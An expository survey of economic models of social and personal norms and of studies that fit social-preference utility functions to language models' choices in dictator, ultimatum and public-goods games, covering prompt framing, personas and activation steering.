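*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) uses the injunctive norm, with a score for how socially appropriate people consider each action. The scores are the same for everyone in a population, and people behave differently because they give those scores different weights.

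Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, replace the shared score with a personal one, P_i(a). Two people who give this score the same weight may behave differently because they disagree about what is right. Capraro and Perc suggest that personal norms matter most in anonymous games.

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, include both kinds of norm:

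U_i(a) = x_i(a) + γ × S_i(a) + δ × P_i(a).

P_i(a) is again the player's own view. S_i(a) is what the player believes society thinks, which may be wrong. The weights γ and δ measure how much the player cares about each.

These three models need ratings from people. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2020), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, instead calculate the score from the payoffs. They assume that players regret getting less than they could have got in another outcome, and that society considers an outcome more appropriate when the players' total regret is smaller.

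In a dictator game with $10 and whole-dollar gifts, a recipient who gets nothing could have got anything from $1 to $10. The recipient's shortfalls from these amounts add up to 55, and the dictator, who has everything, has none. After an equal split, each player's shortfalls add up to 15, for a total of 30. This is the lowest total of any division, so the equal split is the norm. If we rescale the totals so that the best division scores 1 and the worst −1, giving nothing scores −1.

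If the dictator can also take $1, the total regret is 56 for giving nothing, 36 for an equal split and 66 for taking the dollar. The rescaled score for giving nothing rises from −1 to −0.33, so the weight needed to prefer an equal split to giving nothing rises from 2.5 to 3.75. The model predicts the direction of List's result without using anyone's ratings.

However, Capraro and Perc point out that a score of this kind is always higher for an outcome that makes everyone richer. Some people refuse to tell a lie that would benefit both players, and some choose a division that leaves everyone worse off when the instructions describe the better one as morally wrong. A score calculated only from payoffs also stays the same when the experimenter renames the options.

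### Paying people to match the common rating

People asked what society approves of may report their own opinion instead or try to look good. Krupka and Weber addressed this by turning the question into a coordination game. They described a dictator game to 199 people who would not play it, and asked them to rate each possible choice as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end, they drew one situation and one choice at random. Anyone whose rating of that choice matched the most common one in the session earned an extra $5 or $10.

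A participant who personally approves of keeping everything, but thinks most others will rate it very inappropriate, earns more on average by giving that rating too. Paying participants to match others' ratings doesn't guarantee that the ratings reflect a norm, since they could also match by all giving every action the same rating. Krupka and Weber assume that a shared idea of proper behaviour is the most obvious thing to coordinate on. They left out a neutral rating because participants might have coordinated on it instead.

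The four ratings were scored −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, then averaged. Some participants rated a standard game, in which the dictator starts with $10. Others rated a version in which both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same final divisions.

| Dictator and recipient end with | Standard version | Give-or-take version |
|---|---|---|
| **$10 and $0** | −0.80 | −0.90 |
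| **$8 and $2** | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| **$6 and $4** | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| **$5 and $5** | 0.87 | 0.93 |

People considered taking money worse than failing to give it. Ending up with $6 was acceptable if the dictator had given $4, but slightly inappropriate if the dictator had taken $1. The ratings imply that dictators in the give-or-take version should split the money equally more often and end up with $6 to $9 less often.

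Krupka and Weber tested this with 106 new dictators. They estimated the weights with a logit model, which assumes that people choose actions with a higher utility more often but not always. The weights they found can be combined with the ratings to calculate how often each choice should occur:

| Recipient gets | Standard, model | Standard, actual | Give-or-take, model | Give-or-take, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
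| **$0** | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| **$1 to $4** | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| **$5** | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| **More than $5** | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the changes but underestimates their size. It also needs random error to explain gifts of $1 to $4. Without the error, no weight would make any of these gifts the best choice, because their ratings are too low to make up for the money lost. The evidence from framing is also weak, since several other experiments found no reliable difference between giving and taking when the final divisions were the same.

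Ratings of other dictator games help explain more robust findings. In the version of List's game with an option to take $1, the rating for giving nothing rose from −0.75 to −0.26. In a game that dictators could leave without the recipient finding out, people rated leaving at −0.07 and playing but keeping everything at −0.82, although both gave the dictator $10 and the recipient nothing. Reluctant sharers who leave the game can therefore get all the money with much less disapproval.

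Krupka and Weber estimated that their dictators would pay $5.66 to choose a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one, which corresponds to a weight w of 2.83. The estimate was $5.68 for the experiment by Lazear and colleagues, and $2.67 for List's experiment, where dictators divided only $5. These estimates are consistent with w growing in proportion to the stakes, but the data are too imprecise to establish this.

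For the model to work outside small games, the weight must grow with the stakes. With the ratings for the standard version, someone dividing $10,000 would need a w of about 3,000 to prefer an equal split to keeping everything. With a fixed weight of 3, the model would predict no generosity at stakes far below $10,000, yet many kinds of generous behaviour persist at high stakes. Krupka and Weber acknowledge that larger sums will probably require different weights. The weights from their $10 games predicted too many fair choices even in List's $5 game.

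### Waiting at a red light

If people differ in how much they care about norms, that difference should be measurable outside the games it is meant to explain. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) designed a task in which following a rule costs money and helps nobody. Participants walk a figure on a computer screen past five red traffic lights, each of which turns green after five seconds. They start with €8 and lose €0.08 per second. They can walk on at any time, but are told that the rule is to wait for green. Waiting at every light costs €2.

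An outcome-based utility function predicts that nobody will wait at the lights, because waiting benefits no other participant. Of the 552 participants who were given the rule to wait, 62.5 percent waited at all five lights. When the instructions described how the lights worked but didn't mention a rule, only 12.5 percent did. Most people therefore waited because of the stated rule, not simply out of a habit of stopping at red lights.

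After the task, some participants played ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped them by how long they had waited in the task, without telling them. The rule-following groups, made up of those who had waited longest, and the rule-breaking groups both began by contributing about 58 percent of their money. By the last round, the rule-following groups contributed 64 percent and the rule-breaking groups 29 percent. In groups formed at random, contributions fell to just over 40 percent, and waiting time did not predict how much a person contributed.

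We would expect this pattern if the norm is to contribute as long as others do. Rule-followers grouped with rule-breakers see others contributing less and reduce their own contributions. If waiting at the light were only a sign of altruism, rule-followers should have contributed more in the random groups too. However, the result comes from only nine groups of each kind and from a repeated game, in which people can also contribute to encourage others to contribute.

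The evidence from the other games is weaker. In a trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter triples it and the second player decides how much to return. Rule-followers returned more than rule-breakers, but the difference was only marginally significant. Both groups sent about the same amount. Dictators who had waited longer gave slightly more, with a correlation of 0.19 (p = 0.061). In the ultimatum game, the correlation between waiting and the minimum acceptable offer was only 0.03. The most extreme rule-followers demanded an average of €5 out of €16, compared with €2 for the most extreme rule-breakers, but each of these groups had only seven people.

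A simpler task may measure rule-following more precisely. Participants put balls into one of two buckets, and the rule is to use the one that pays less. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found a correlation of 0.41 between following this rule and giving in the dictator game. *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) reports similar choices in the task across five countries.

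### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Norms are not the only way to put morality into a utility function. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who partly asks what would happen if everyone acted alike. If x(s, t) is the money a player gets from strategy s when the partner uses t, the player's utility is

U(s, t) = (1 − k) × x(s, t) + k × x(s, s).

The degree of morality, k, runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a player who always does what would be best if everyone did it. This standard resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A player can apply it without believing that their partner will do the same.

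In the running example, Row's utilities are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 3k |
| **Row defects** | 5 − 4k | 1 |

Row would get 3 if everyone cooperated and 1 if everyone defected. Against a defector, cooperating earns Row no money but gives a utility of 3k, while defecting gives 1, so cooperation is a best reply once k reaches 1/3. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, while cooperating gives 3, so cooperation is a best reply once k reaches 1/2.

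Inequity-averse players cooperate only if they are confident that their partner will too. By contrast, a *homo moralis* with k above 1/2 cooperates whatever the partner does. One with k between 1/3 and 1/2 cooperates with a defector but defects against a cooperator, because in this game defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and only 1 more against a defector.

If the player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperation is the better choice when

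k ≥ (1 + p)/(3 + p).

At p = 0.4, this threshold is 0.41. If 40 percent of people have a k above 0.41, a cooperation rate of 40 percent can be an equilibrium in which everyone has correct beliefs. Inequity aversion and Rabin's model of reciprocity cannot produce such an equilibrium in this game.

The calculation assumes that players choose between always cooperating and always defecting. If they can randomise, they may ask what would happen if everyone randomised in the same way. Two players with the same k between 1/4 and 2/3 then have an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is 43 percent when k = 0.4.

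In other games, *homo moralis* is hard to distinguish from a linear altruist. In the linear public-goods game, a player contributes if k is at least (1 − m)/[m(n − 1)], and the same condition applies to an altruist who puts weight k on others' money. In a group of four, the threshold is 0.5 when m is 0.4 and 0.08 when m is 0.8. Contributions should rise sharply with m unless hardly anyone has a k between these thresholds. Struwe and colleagues found almost no change.

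This kind of morality alone doesn't explain giving in the dictator game either. Suppose a player doesn't know whether they will be the dictator or the recipient. If everyone gives s out of 10, the player's expected payoff is (10 − s)/2 + s/2 = 5, whatever s is. Giving doesn't raise the expected payoff even when everyone does it, so a player with k below 1 gives nothing. The result changes if an extra dollar matters more to someone who has less, or if the player also has social preferences.

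### Why partial morality might evolve

Alger and Weibull derived this utility function by asking which preferences would survive if people inherited or learned them, and if preferences spread when the people who held them earned more money. People in this model cannot see each other's preferences, but similar people may be more likely to meet. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency as the probability that someone with a rare preference meets another person who has it.

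Suppose almost everyone uses strategy t and a few newcomers use s. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ, so their average payoff is

(1 − σ) × x(s, t) + σ × x(s, s).

This is the utility function of a *homo moralis* with k = σ. In a population of such people, each already uses the strategy that would earn a rare newcomer the most, so newcomers who behave differently cannot do better. Alger and Weibull prove that these preferences are evolutionarily stable in this sense, while preferences that lead to different behaviour are not. Selfishness is stable only when σ is zero, as it is when people meet completely at random.

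In the running example, a few cooperators in a population of defectors earn an average of 3σ, so they do better than the defectors if σ is above 1/3. A few defectors in a population of cooperators earn an average of 5 − 4σ, so they do worse than the cooperators if σ is above 1/2. These are the same thresholds as for k. For siblings who each copy a randomly chosen parent, σ is 1/2, because when one sibling copies a rare trait from a parent, the other copies the same parent half the time.

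Mintz and Fu (2024), in *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, simulate evolution in the prisoner's dilemma without assortative matching. One of their four norms, universalizability, has the same formula as *homo moralis*. The others are compassion (caring about the partner's payoff), reciprocity (matching the partner's strategy) and equity (keeping payoffs close). Compassion and universalizability led to cooperation in many versions of the game, while reciprocity and equity did not on their own.

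This is compatible with the result that selfishness is stable under random matching, because players in these simulations can see and respond to each other's strategies. Mintz and Fu explain that moderately compassionate players cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which protects cooperators from exploitation. This requires T + S to be less than R + P. In the running example T + S is 5 and R + P is 4, so moderately compassionate players cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. The simulations are therefore no reason to expect cooperation in that game.

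### Evidence that people think this way

A utility function that could have evolved may not describe people today. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) had participants play several social dilemmas and jointly estimated their social preferences and degree of morality. Participants differed widely, but most showed some combination of the two. A researcher whose model leaves out morality may therefore mistake it for altruism or guilt about being ahead. A model of *homo moralis* without social preferences is also incomplete.

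People also use this kind of reasoning to judge others. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine and colleagues asked participants to judge actions such as using a more effective fishing hook in a shared lake. Participants considered this less acceptable when many others would also want to use such a hook, even if nobody else actually used one. The experiments measured moral judgments rather than willingness to give up money to avoid an action, so they support the reasoning behind *homo moralis* more than any particular value of k.

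### Is the explanation circular?

If people rate equal splits as right and also choose them, the ratings may just be another description of the choices. A utility function that includes the ratings would then fit the data without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* discusses two similar mistakes, equating norms with regular behaviour and equating them with beliefs about what is right. Neither view allows for people who recognise a norm and break it.

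In the standard version of Krupka and Weber's dictator game, 83 percent of raters considered the equal split very appropriate, but only 15 percent of dictators chose it. The raters were therefore not predicting what people would do. Dictators also couldn't have used the ratings to justify their own decisions, because different people did the rating.

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, tested whether people with money at stake see the norm differently from observers. They collected separate ratings from dictators, recipients and third parties, and found that the ratings did not depend on the role.

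Personal norms are more vulnerable to the objection, because the same person supplies both the rating and the choice, and researchers cannot pay people for honest opinions about right and wrong. Bašić and Verrina reduced the problem by asking 250 people for their ratings online about four weeks before they played the games in a laboratory. The participants didn't know they would play the games they had rated. Personal norms still predicted choices among people who said they didn't remember the online part well. They also predicted choices when even the experimenters couldn't link decisions to names.

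Participants are unlikely to have rated actions only by how much they would like to choose them, which would make it circular to explain their choices by those ratings. If they had, adding money and social norms to the model should not have improved its predictions, but it did. Personal ratings also predicted choices among actions that would be near the bottom of a person's ranking under this explanation. These results do not establish that personal norms cause the choices, since a generous person may both approve of sharing and enjoy it.

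Experiments that draw attention to norms provide better evidence of a causal effect. Capraro and Perc describe one in which asking people what they personally considered morally right increased their donations to charity by 44 percent. But people may have given more partly because the question suggested what the experimenter wanted. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that participants in their traffic-light task may also have been doing what the experimenter expected, though they count this as following a norm too. That makes their theory harder to refute, because any obedience in the laboratory then counts as support.

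The explanation is incomplete even when it isn't circular. Ratings from one game don't show what people would consider right in another, so researchers have to collect new ratings for each situation. Scores calculated from payoffs, such as those based on regret, don't require ratings, but they don't account for the effects of wording.

### When personal and social norms conflict

Bašić and Verrina studied four games: a dictator game, a version in which the recipient lost 40 percent of any gift, an ultimatum game, and a game in which a third person could pay to punish an ungenerous dictator. They found correlations of 0.65 to 0.76 between people's personal ratings and their beliefs about society's ratings. But the two ratings differed in about half of all cases, so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

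Across the four games combined, when choices were private, people would give up about €4.20 to move from an action they personally considered very inappropriate to one they considered very appropriate. They would give up about €2.30 to make the same move in terms of what they believed society considered appropriate. Personal norms had a statistically significant effect in every game, and social norms did in all except the ultimatum game.

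Other participants knew in advance that they would have to stand up, say their first name and read their choices aloud. Across the four games combined, this roughly tripled the weight on social norms and hardly changed the weight on personal norms. The increase was clear in both dictator games but not in the other two games.

For example, using invented ratings, suppose a dictator with €10 believes that society rates keeping everything at −0.8 and splitting equally at 0.9, but personally rates them at 0 and 0.4. With the estimated dictator-game weights, the higher ratings for splitting are worth about €2.50 in private, which is less than the €5 it costs. In public they are worth about €5.30, so the dictator splits the money even though their personal ratings are the same.

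Capraro and Perc argue that personal norms explain behaviour in more games than social norms do. They cite Schram and Charness, who gave dictators advice about what others thought they should do. The advice increased giving only when choices were public. In another experiment, people whose personal norm conflicted with what most others did tended to follow their personal norm. But when personal and injunctive norms conflicted in a trade-off between equality and the total payoff, some people followed one and some followed the other.

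Bašić and Verrina's results support giving personal norms more weight than social norms in private choices, while still including social norms. They compared models with personal norms, social norms or both, using data from each of the four games and the combined data, separately for private and public choices. By a measure that slightly penalizes extra parameters, the model with both kinds of norm was best in 9 out of 10 comparisons. By a measure with a stricter penalty, it was best in 5, and the model with only personal norms was best in 4.

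People can also disagree about what society expects, which an average rating hides. *Social norms with private values* (D'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2020) presents a model in which both the average and the spread of these expectations matter. In the paper's variant of the dictator game, giving varied more when people's views of what others considered right differed more.

### Are norms and social preferences separate causes?

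Kimbrough and Vostroknutov argue that models of social preferences work when their built-in idea of fairness happens to match the norm. On this view, inequity aversion is a special case of following norms. The formulas allow this interpretation, because if the score of a division is minus the gap between the players' payoffs, a norm-follower who is ahead has the same utility as a Fehr-Schmidt player with β = w. An experiment that changes only the amounts of money cannot distinguish the two.

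One way to separate the two is to remove other people from the decision and then add them back. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, did this in online experiments with 14,034 people, using a simpler traffic-light task. Participants lost about half their possible earnings if they waited at a single red light, and nobody else was affected. Between 55 and 70 percent waited, depending on the version. In a version without a traffic light, about 60 percent followed an equally pointless rule.

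In one of these experiments, Gächter and colleagues provisionally donated $1 to the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule. Rule-following rose from 55 to 61 percent. When breaking the rule also brought a 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the task, it rose to 78 percent. Concern for others and fear of punishment therefore had some effect, but most people who obeyed didn't need either.

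Expectations about other people explained part of the remaining obedience. When participants decided whether to follow the rule at different levels of compliance by others, 28 percent followed it if hardly anyone else did, and 56 percent if almost everyone did. About a quarter of participants in the basic task followed the rule whatever others did or thought, which Gächter and colleagues treat as an estimate of how many people respect rules for their own sake.

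These results are strong evidence that people follow norms even when they have no reason to care about anyone's payoff. They are weaker evidence about how much social preferences add. Cancelling a donation may also make breaking the rule seem more wrong, so some of the increase of about seven percentage points could come from a stronger norm. The traffic-light task also states its rule openly, whereas a dictator has to infer what is right, so the balance between the two motives may differ in games about sharing money. Fehr and Charness list the relationship between social norms and social preferences among the important open questions.

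## The social preferences of language models

Researchers can give a language model the instructions for a dictator or ultimatum game, ask it for a number, and fit the same utility functions to its answers as to people's choices. The money is imaginary, however, since nobody pays the model. Researchers can also ask one model the same question thousands of times, each in a fresh conversation, which they cannot do with a person.

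### How to fit a utility function to a model's answers

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because it draws each piece of text at random from a set of candidates and favours those with higher internal scores. Researchers therefore repeat the prompt and count how often each answer comes up. They then look for parameters that give frequent answers a higher utility than rare ones. An error term, λ, allows for answers that are not the best ones according to the formula. In the usual version, the odds of choosing option A over option B are

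exp[(utility of A − utility of B)/λ].

The model almost always picks the option with the higher utility when λ is close to zero, and picks almost at random when λ is very large.

Suppose a model can keep 10 and leave the other player nothing, or take 5 each. The Fehr-Schmidt formula values these options at 10 − 10β and 5. If the model picks the equal split in 80 of 100 runs, a logit choice rule with noise λ gives 10β − 5 = 1.39λ. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.64 fits this result, but so does a λ of 2 with a β of 0.78. The researcher can tell them apart by adding a second choice in which the equal split pays a different amount. If it pays only 4 each, the predicted share of equal splits is 60 percent under the first pair of values and 71 percent under the second. Estimating α also requires choices in which the model can end up with less than the other player.

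Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this formula exactly describes a model that answers with a single token, the unit of text that models process. The model's internal scores act as utilities, and its temperature, which controls how random the output is, acts as λ. So some set of utilities always reproduces a model's answers to a single list of options, whatever produced those answers. For example, a program that always named the middle number would look strongly averse to inequality if asked to divide 10. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a model cares about anyone. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fit such functions in *What Do LLMs Want?* but state that language models don't want anything.

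The formula is more informative if the same parameters still predict answers when the options change. Buchanan and Foster tested this on 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models chose between investments, so the study measures attitudes to risk, not social preferences. All 12 were risk-averse, though the degree varied by a factor of almost four. They favoured investments with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

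The models were much less consistent when details that shouldn't matter changed. When the two investments were identical, GPT-4o picked one of the two labels more than 99 percent of the time on average. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two. The option to take money in List's dictator games makes the other options look less selfish, but a bad investment has no such effect. If choices about sharing money are equally sensitive to order and irrelevant options, a fitted α or β will partly reflect the layout of the prompt.

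### Equal splits in the dictator game

Cook and colleagues collected about 120 dictator-game answers from each of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some prompts asked the model to advise "Player A", some addressed it directly as a player, and some described the game in the third person and asked it to take the role of Player A. The table shows the estimated share given away when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation. The values are converted because the paper reports its parameters as logarithms and swaps the letters usually used for them.

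| Model | Advising | Playing, first person | Playing, third person | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral v0.3** | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| **Mistral Small 3.1** | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| **Mistral Small 3.2** | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| **OLMo 2** | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| **Phi 4** | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| **Phi 4 Reasoning** | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
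| **Phi 4 Reasoning Plus** | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| **Gemma 3** | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Human dictators give between 20 and 28 percent of the pot on average, and many give nothing. Most of these models gave more than the human average when they played, and several almost always gave something. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, so there was no variation from which to estimate its parameters.

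Cook and colleagues conclude that all the fitted models except Maverick are more averse to inequality than people usually are, but the values in the table are not reliable enough to show how much more. Each extra unit a dictator gives away changes their own money and the gap between the players in a fixed proportion, so choices in this game cannot determine α, β and λ separately, just as in the example with a single choice. For Phi 4, halving λ and lowering β to 0.99 and α to 0.66 gives exactly the same predictions. So does cutting λ to a quarter of its original value and lowering β to 0.75 and α to 0.08. The data support a β above 0.5 for eight of the models, which is higher than the human average of about 0.33, but they don't show that the models are more envious than people.

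The models may also have misread the game. In these prompts, Player B could reject the offer, but Player A would then keep the whole pot, so a rejection could only help Player A. Phi 4 still justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Gemma 3 justified its tiny offers by saying that the other player would prefer something to nothing. Both explanations fit the ultimatum game rather than this one. If these explanations reflect how the models chose their offers, some of the apparent generosity was an attempt to avoid losing money through a rejection, which couldn't happen in this game.

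An equal split in the standard dictator game does not by itself establish fairness, though earlier researchers had interpreted ChatGPT-3.5's equal splits that way. Changing the price of giving is a better test. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, multiplied the donated money by different factors, much as Andreoni and Miller had done with students. When each token is worth more to the recipient, an inequality-averse dictator should give fewer tokens and an altruist more, but a dictator who finds half an obvious answer should keep giving half. ChatGPT-3.5's answers fitted the last description, while GPT-4o's choices looked more like altruism than inequality aversion.

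Estimates from the ultimatum game have their own problems. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, report an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542 for Gemma-7B, an early Google model. They describe this as a reversal of the human pattern, in which α is larger than β. But Nunnari and Pozzi found that α exceeded β in fewer than half of the human estimates. The α for Gemma-7B is also doubtful, because the model accepted almost any positive offer, and a player who accepts 1 out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. However, the sums ranged from 2 to 10 and offers were whole numbers, so in the smallest games even the lowest positive offer was a large share. The β comes from the model's average offer, which may reflect the risk of rejection rather than an aversion to getting more than the responder.

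### Changing the prompt or the model's internal state

Who the model is acting for often matters more than anything else in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to give away 1 percent but gave about 45 percent when it played. An outcome-based utility function cannot explain this if the advice is meant to serve the same preferences. The model may be treating advice as a request to maximise the user's money. Phi 4 and OLMo 2, however, recommended about half in both roles.

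Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader could offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer refused, the trader would sell at the full market price, so the most profitable discount was zero. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and other models also moved towards zero. The mathematics is the same as in the dictator game, but giving an institutional buyer a discount is different from giving money to a stranger, and people might offer nothing too. The result is further evidence that utility has to depend on the description as well as the money, but it doesn't show that language models are less consistent than people.

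Giving the models a persona had less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans with different jobs, ages and home towns. These personas accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's answers but less than 6 percent in any other model's. The other models mostly kept recommending near-equal splits but changed the justification. One persona, an accountant, offered 45 percent because it was "a practical approach".

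A more direct method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Cook and colleagues ran models on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described a "rationally optimizing agent" and the other a "fair and equitable agent". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, called a control vector. The vectors came from the currency version, but adding multiples of them while the models played the ordinary dictator game also moved offers towards zero or towards half, depending on the sign. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 started to share. This is good evidence that something inside the models affects their offers in both versions of the game. It could be a representation of what fair agents do in stories and textbooks, which the model uses to continue the text, rather than a preference of its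 own.

A single wording can mislead, so *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes a more systematic procedure that combines several system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) with neutral rewordings of each dictator game. The rewordings help to separate a model's usual behaviour from its reaction to a particular phrase. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) instead isolates the effect of one word by calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker before it divides $100.

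### Offers above half

In the ultimatum game, some models offer more than almost any person would. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for offers and for the lowest share they would accept. The sums to be split were $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times and discarded invalid answers.

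| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B** | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| **Mistral 7B v0.2** | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 67.9% | 36.3% |

In the ultimatum game, people offer about 40 percent on average, and most reject offers of 20 percent or less. With $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent when playing for itself and about 20 percent when advising a person. Hardly any human proposers make either offer, so it is misleading that Llama 3.3 seems to come closest to the human average.

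Inequity aversion cannot explain offers above half. A linear altruist who values the other player's money more than their own would make such offers, but would also accept any offer as a responder. Neither account fits Mistral, which offered 62 percent on average but demanded about 47 percent as a responder.

The models' written explanations mostly mention the risk of rejection. In one case, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving $9 to make acceptance more likely. The risk of rejection is a poor reason to offer more than half, since a responder with ordinary fairness preferences accepts an equal split. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to be helpful and polite. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the models with versions without this training.

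Offering very little can be just as costly. GPT-5 mini comes closest to the standard prediction for selfish players, but playing that equilibrium against people does not maximise its user's money, because people reject the offers it recommends. If people refuse anything below 25 percent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, its advice to someone bargaining with another person forfeits about 92 percent of what the proposer could have earned.

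*Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) asked people to judge models that act for them in the dictator and ultimatum games. They thought a model that makes the offer should be neither ungenerous nor too generous, but they didn't object to a model that enforces fairness as the responder.

Larger sums changed several models' offers much more than they change people's. Raising the stakes from $10 to $10,000 lowered the average offer by about 15 percentage points for the DeepSeek model, 28 for Llama 3.3 and 40 for Llama 3.2. In the human data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, offers changed by less than six points across the whole range of stakes. GPT-5 mini hardly reacted, and Gemma 3's offers rose. When Gemma 3 advised a person who was bargaining with an AI, its fitted offer rose from about zero at $10 to 86 percent at $10,000, which no utility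 function for people predicts.

### Can models tell the two games apart?

People give less in the dictator game than they offer in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested whether ten language models make the same distinction. It copied the instructions of a 2011 experiment by Andersen and others in northeast India, where 916 people played for 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model gave 3,000 answers, 150 for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth.

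Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. No mixture of selfishness and concern for others explains why someone would give more when rejection is impossible. These five models probably failed to take into account the responder's power to reject an offer, so their ultimatum offers are a poor basis for estimating preferences.

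Four models always offered more in the ultimatum game than the people in the Indian experiment did, two always offered less, and the other four offered more at some stakes and less at others. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee. Human offers fell as the stakes rose, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily. The models also tended to offer less when told they already had 493 rupees, whereas earlier earnings did not significantly affect people's offers.

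Polachek and colleagues then added a sentence asking the models to answer as a human would. Most models raised their offers, including several that were already more generous than people and so moved further from human behaviour.

Newer versions do not consistently play more like people or more selfishly. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered much less than people, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered more than people. GPT-5.1 also offered more than people in this study, but GPT-5 mini, a smaller model from the same company, offered very little in Araujo and Uhlig's study. The prompts also differed, so the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini is not entirely due to the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which none of these studies tested. The results for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a weak guide to how these newer models would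 play.

### Separating preferences from poor decisions

A model that contributes little to a public good may put no value on the other player's money, or it may fail to think ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both possibilities together. Their utility function is

U_i = w × [(1 − s) × x_i + s × x_j] − q × |x_i − x_j| + v × E,

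where s is the share of the concern for money that goes to the other player, q is the dislike of inequality and E is an environmental benefit or harm. The weights w, v and the size of q add up to 1. A separate set of parameters describes imperfect decisions. They cover how reliably the model picks the best action, how often it answers at random, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, and whether it tends to repeat its last action.

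Abels and colleagues tested three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played a public-goods game, a shared-resource game, and a game in which low contributions risk a collective loss. Each game lasted one to five rounds, with a partner that followed a rule stated in the prompt. The models also answered 15 sets of one-shot choices, including Andreoni and Miller's tasks, which vary the price of giving, and Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test.

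In the one-shot choices, all three models had an s of about one-half, so they valued the other person's money as much as their own. For a linear altruist, this means an a of 1, compared with about 0.27 for the students in Charness and Rabin's experiments, which made the models look far more generous than people. In all three games, however, s was close to zero, and the models looked much more selfish. The difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning alone cannot explain it.

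Blanco and colleagues found that people are not perfectly consistent across such tasks either. The comparison is limited because the models' partners followed fixed, announced rules, which may have made the games look like optimisation problems. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game.

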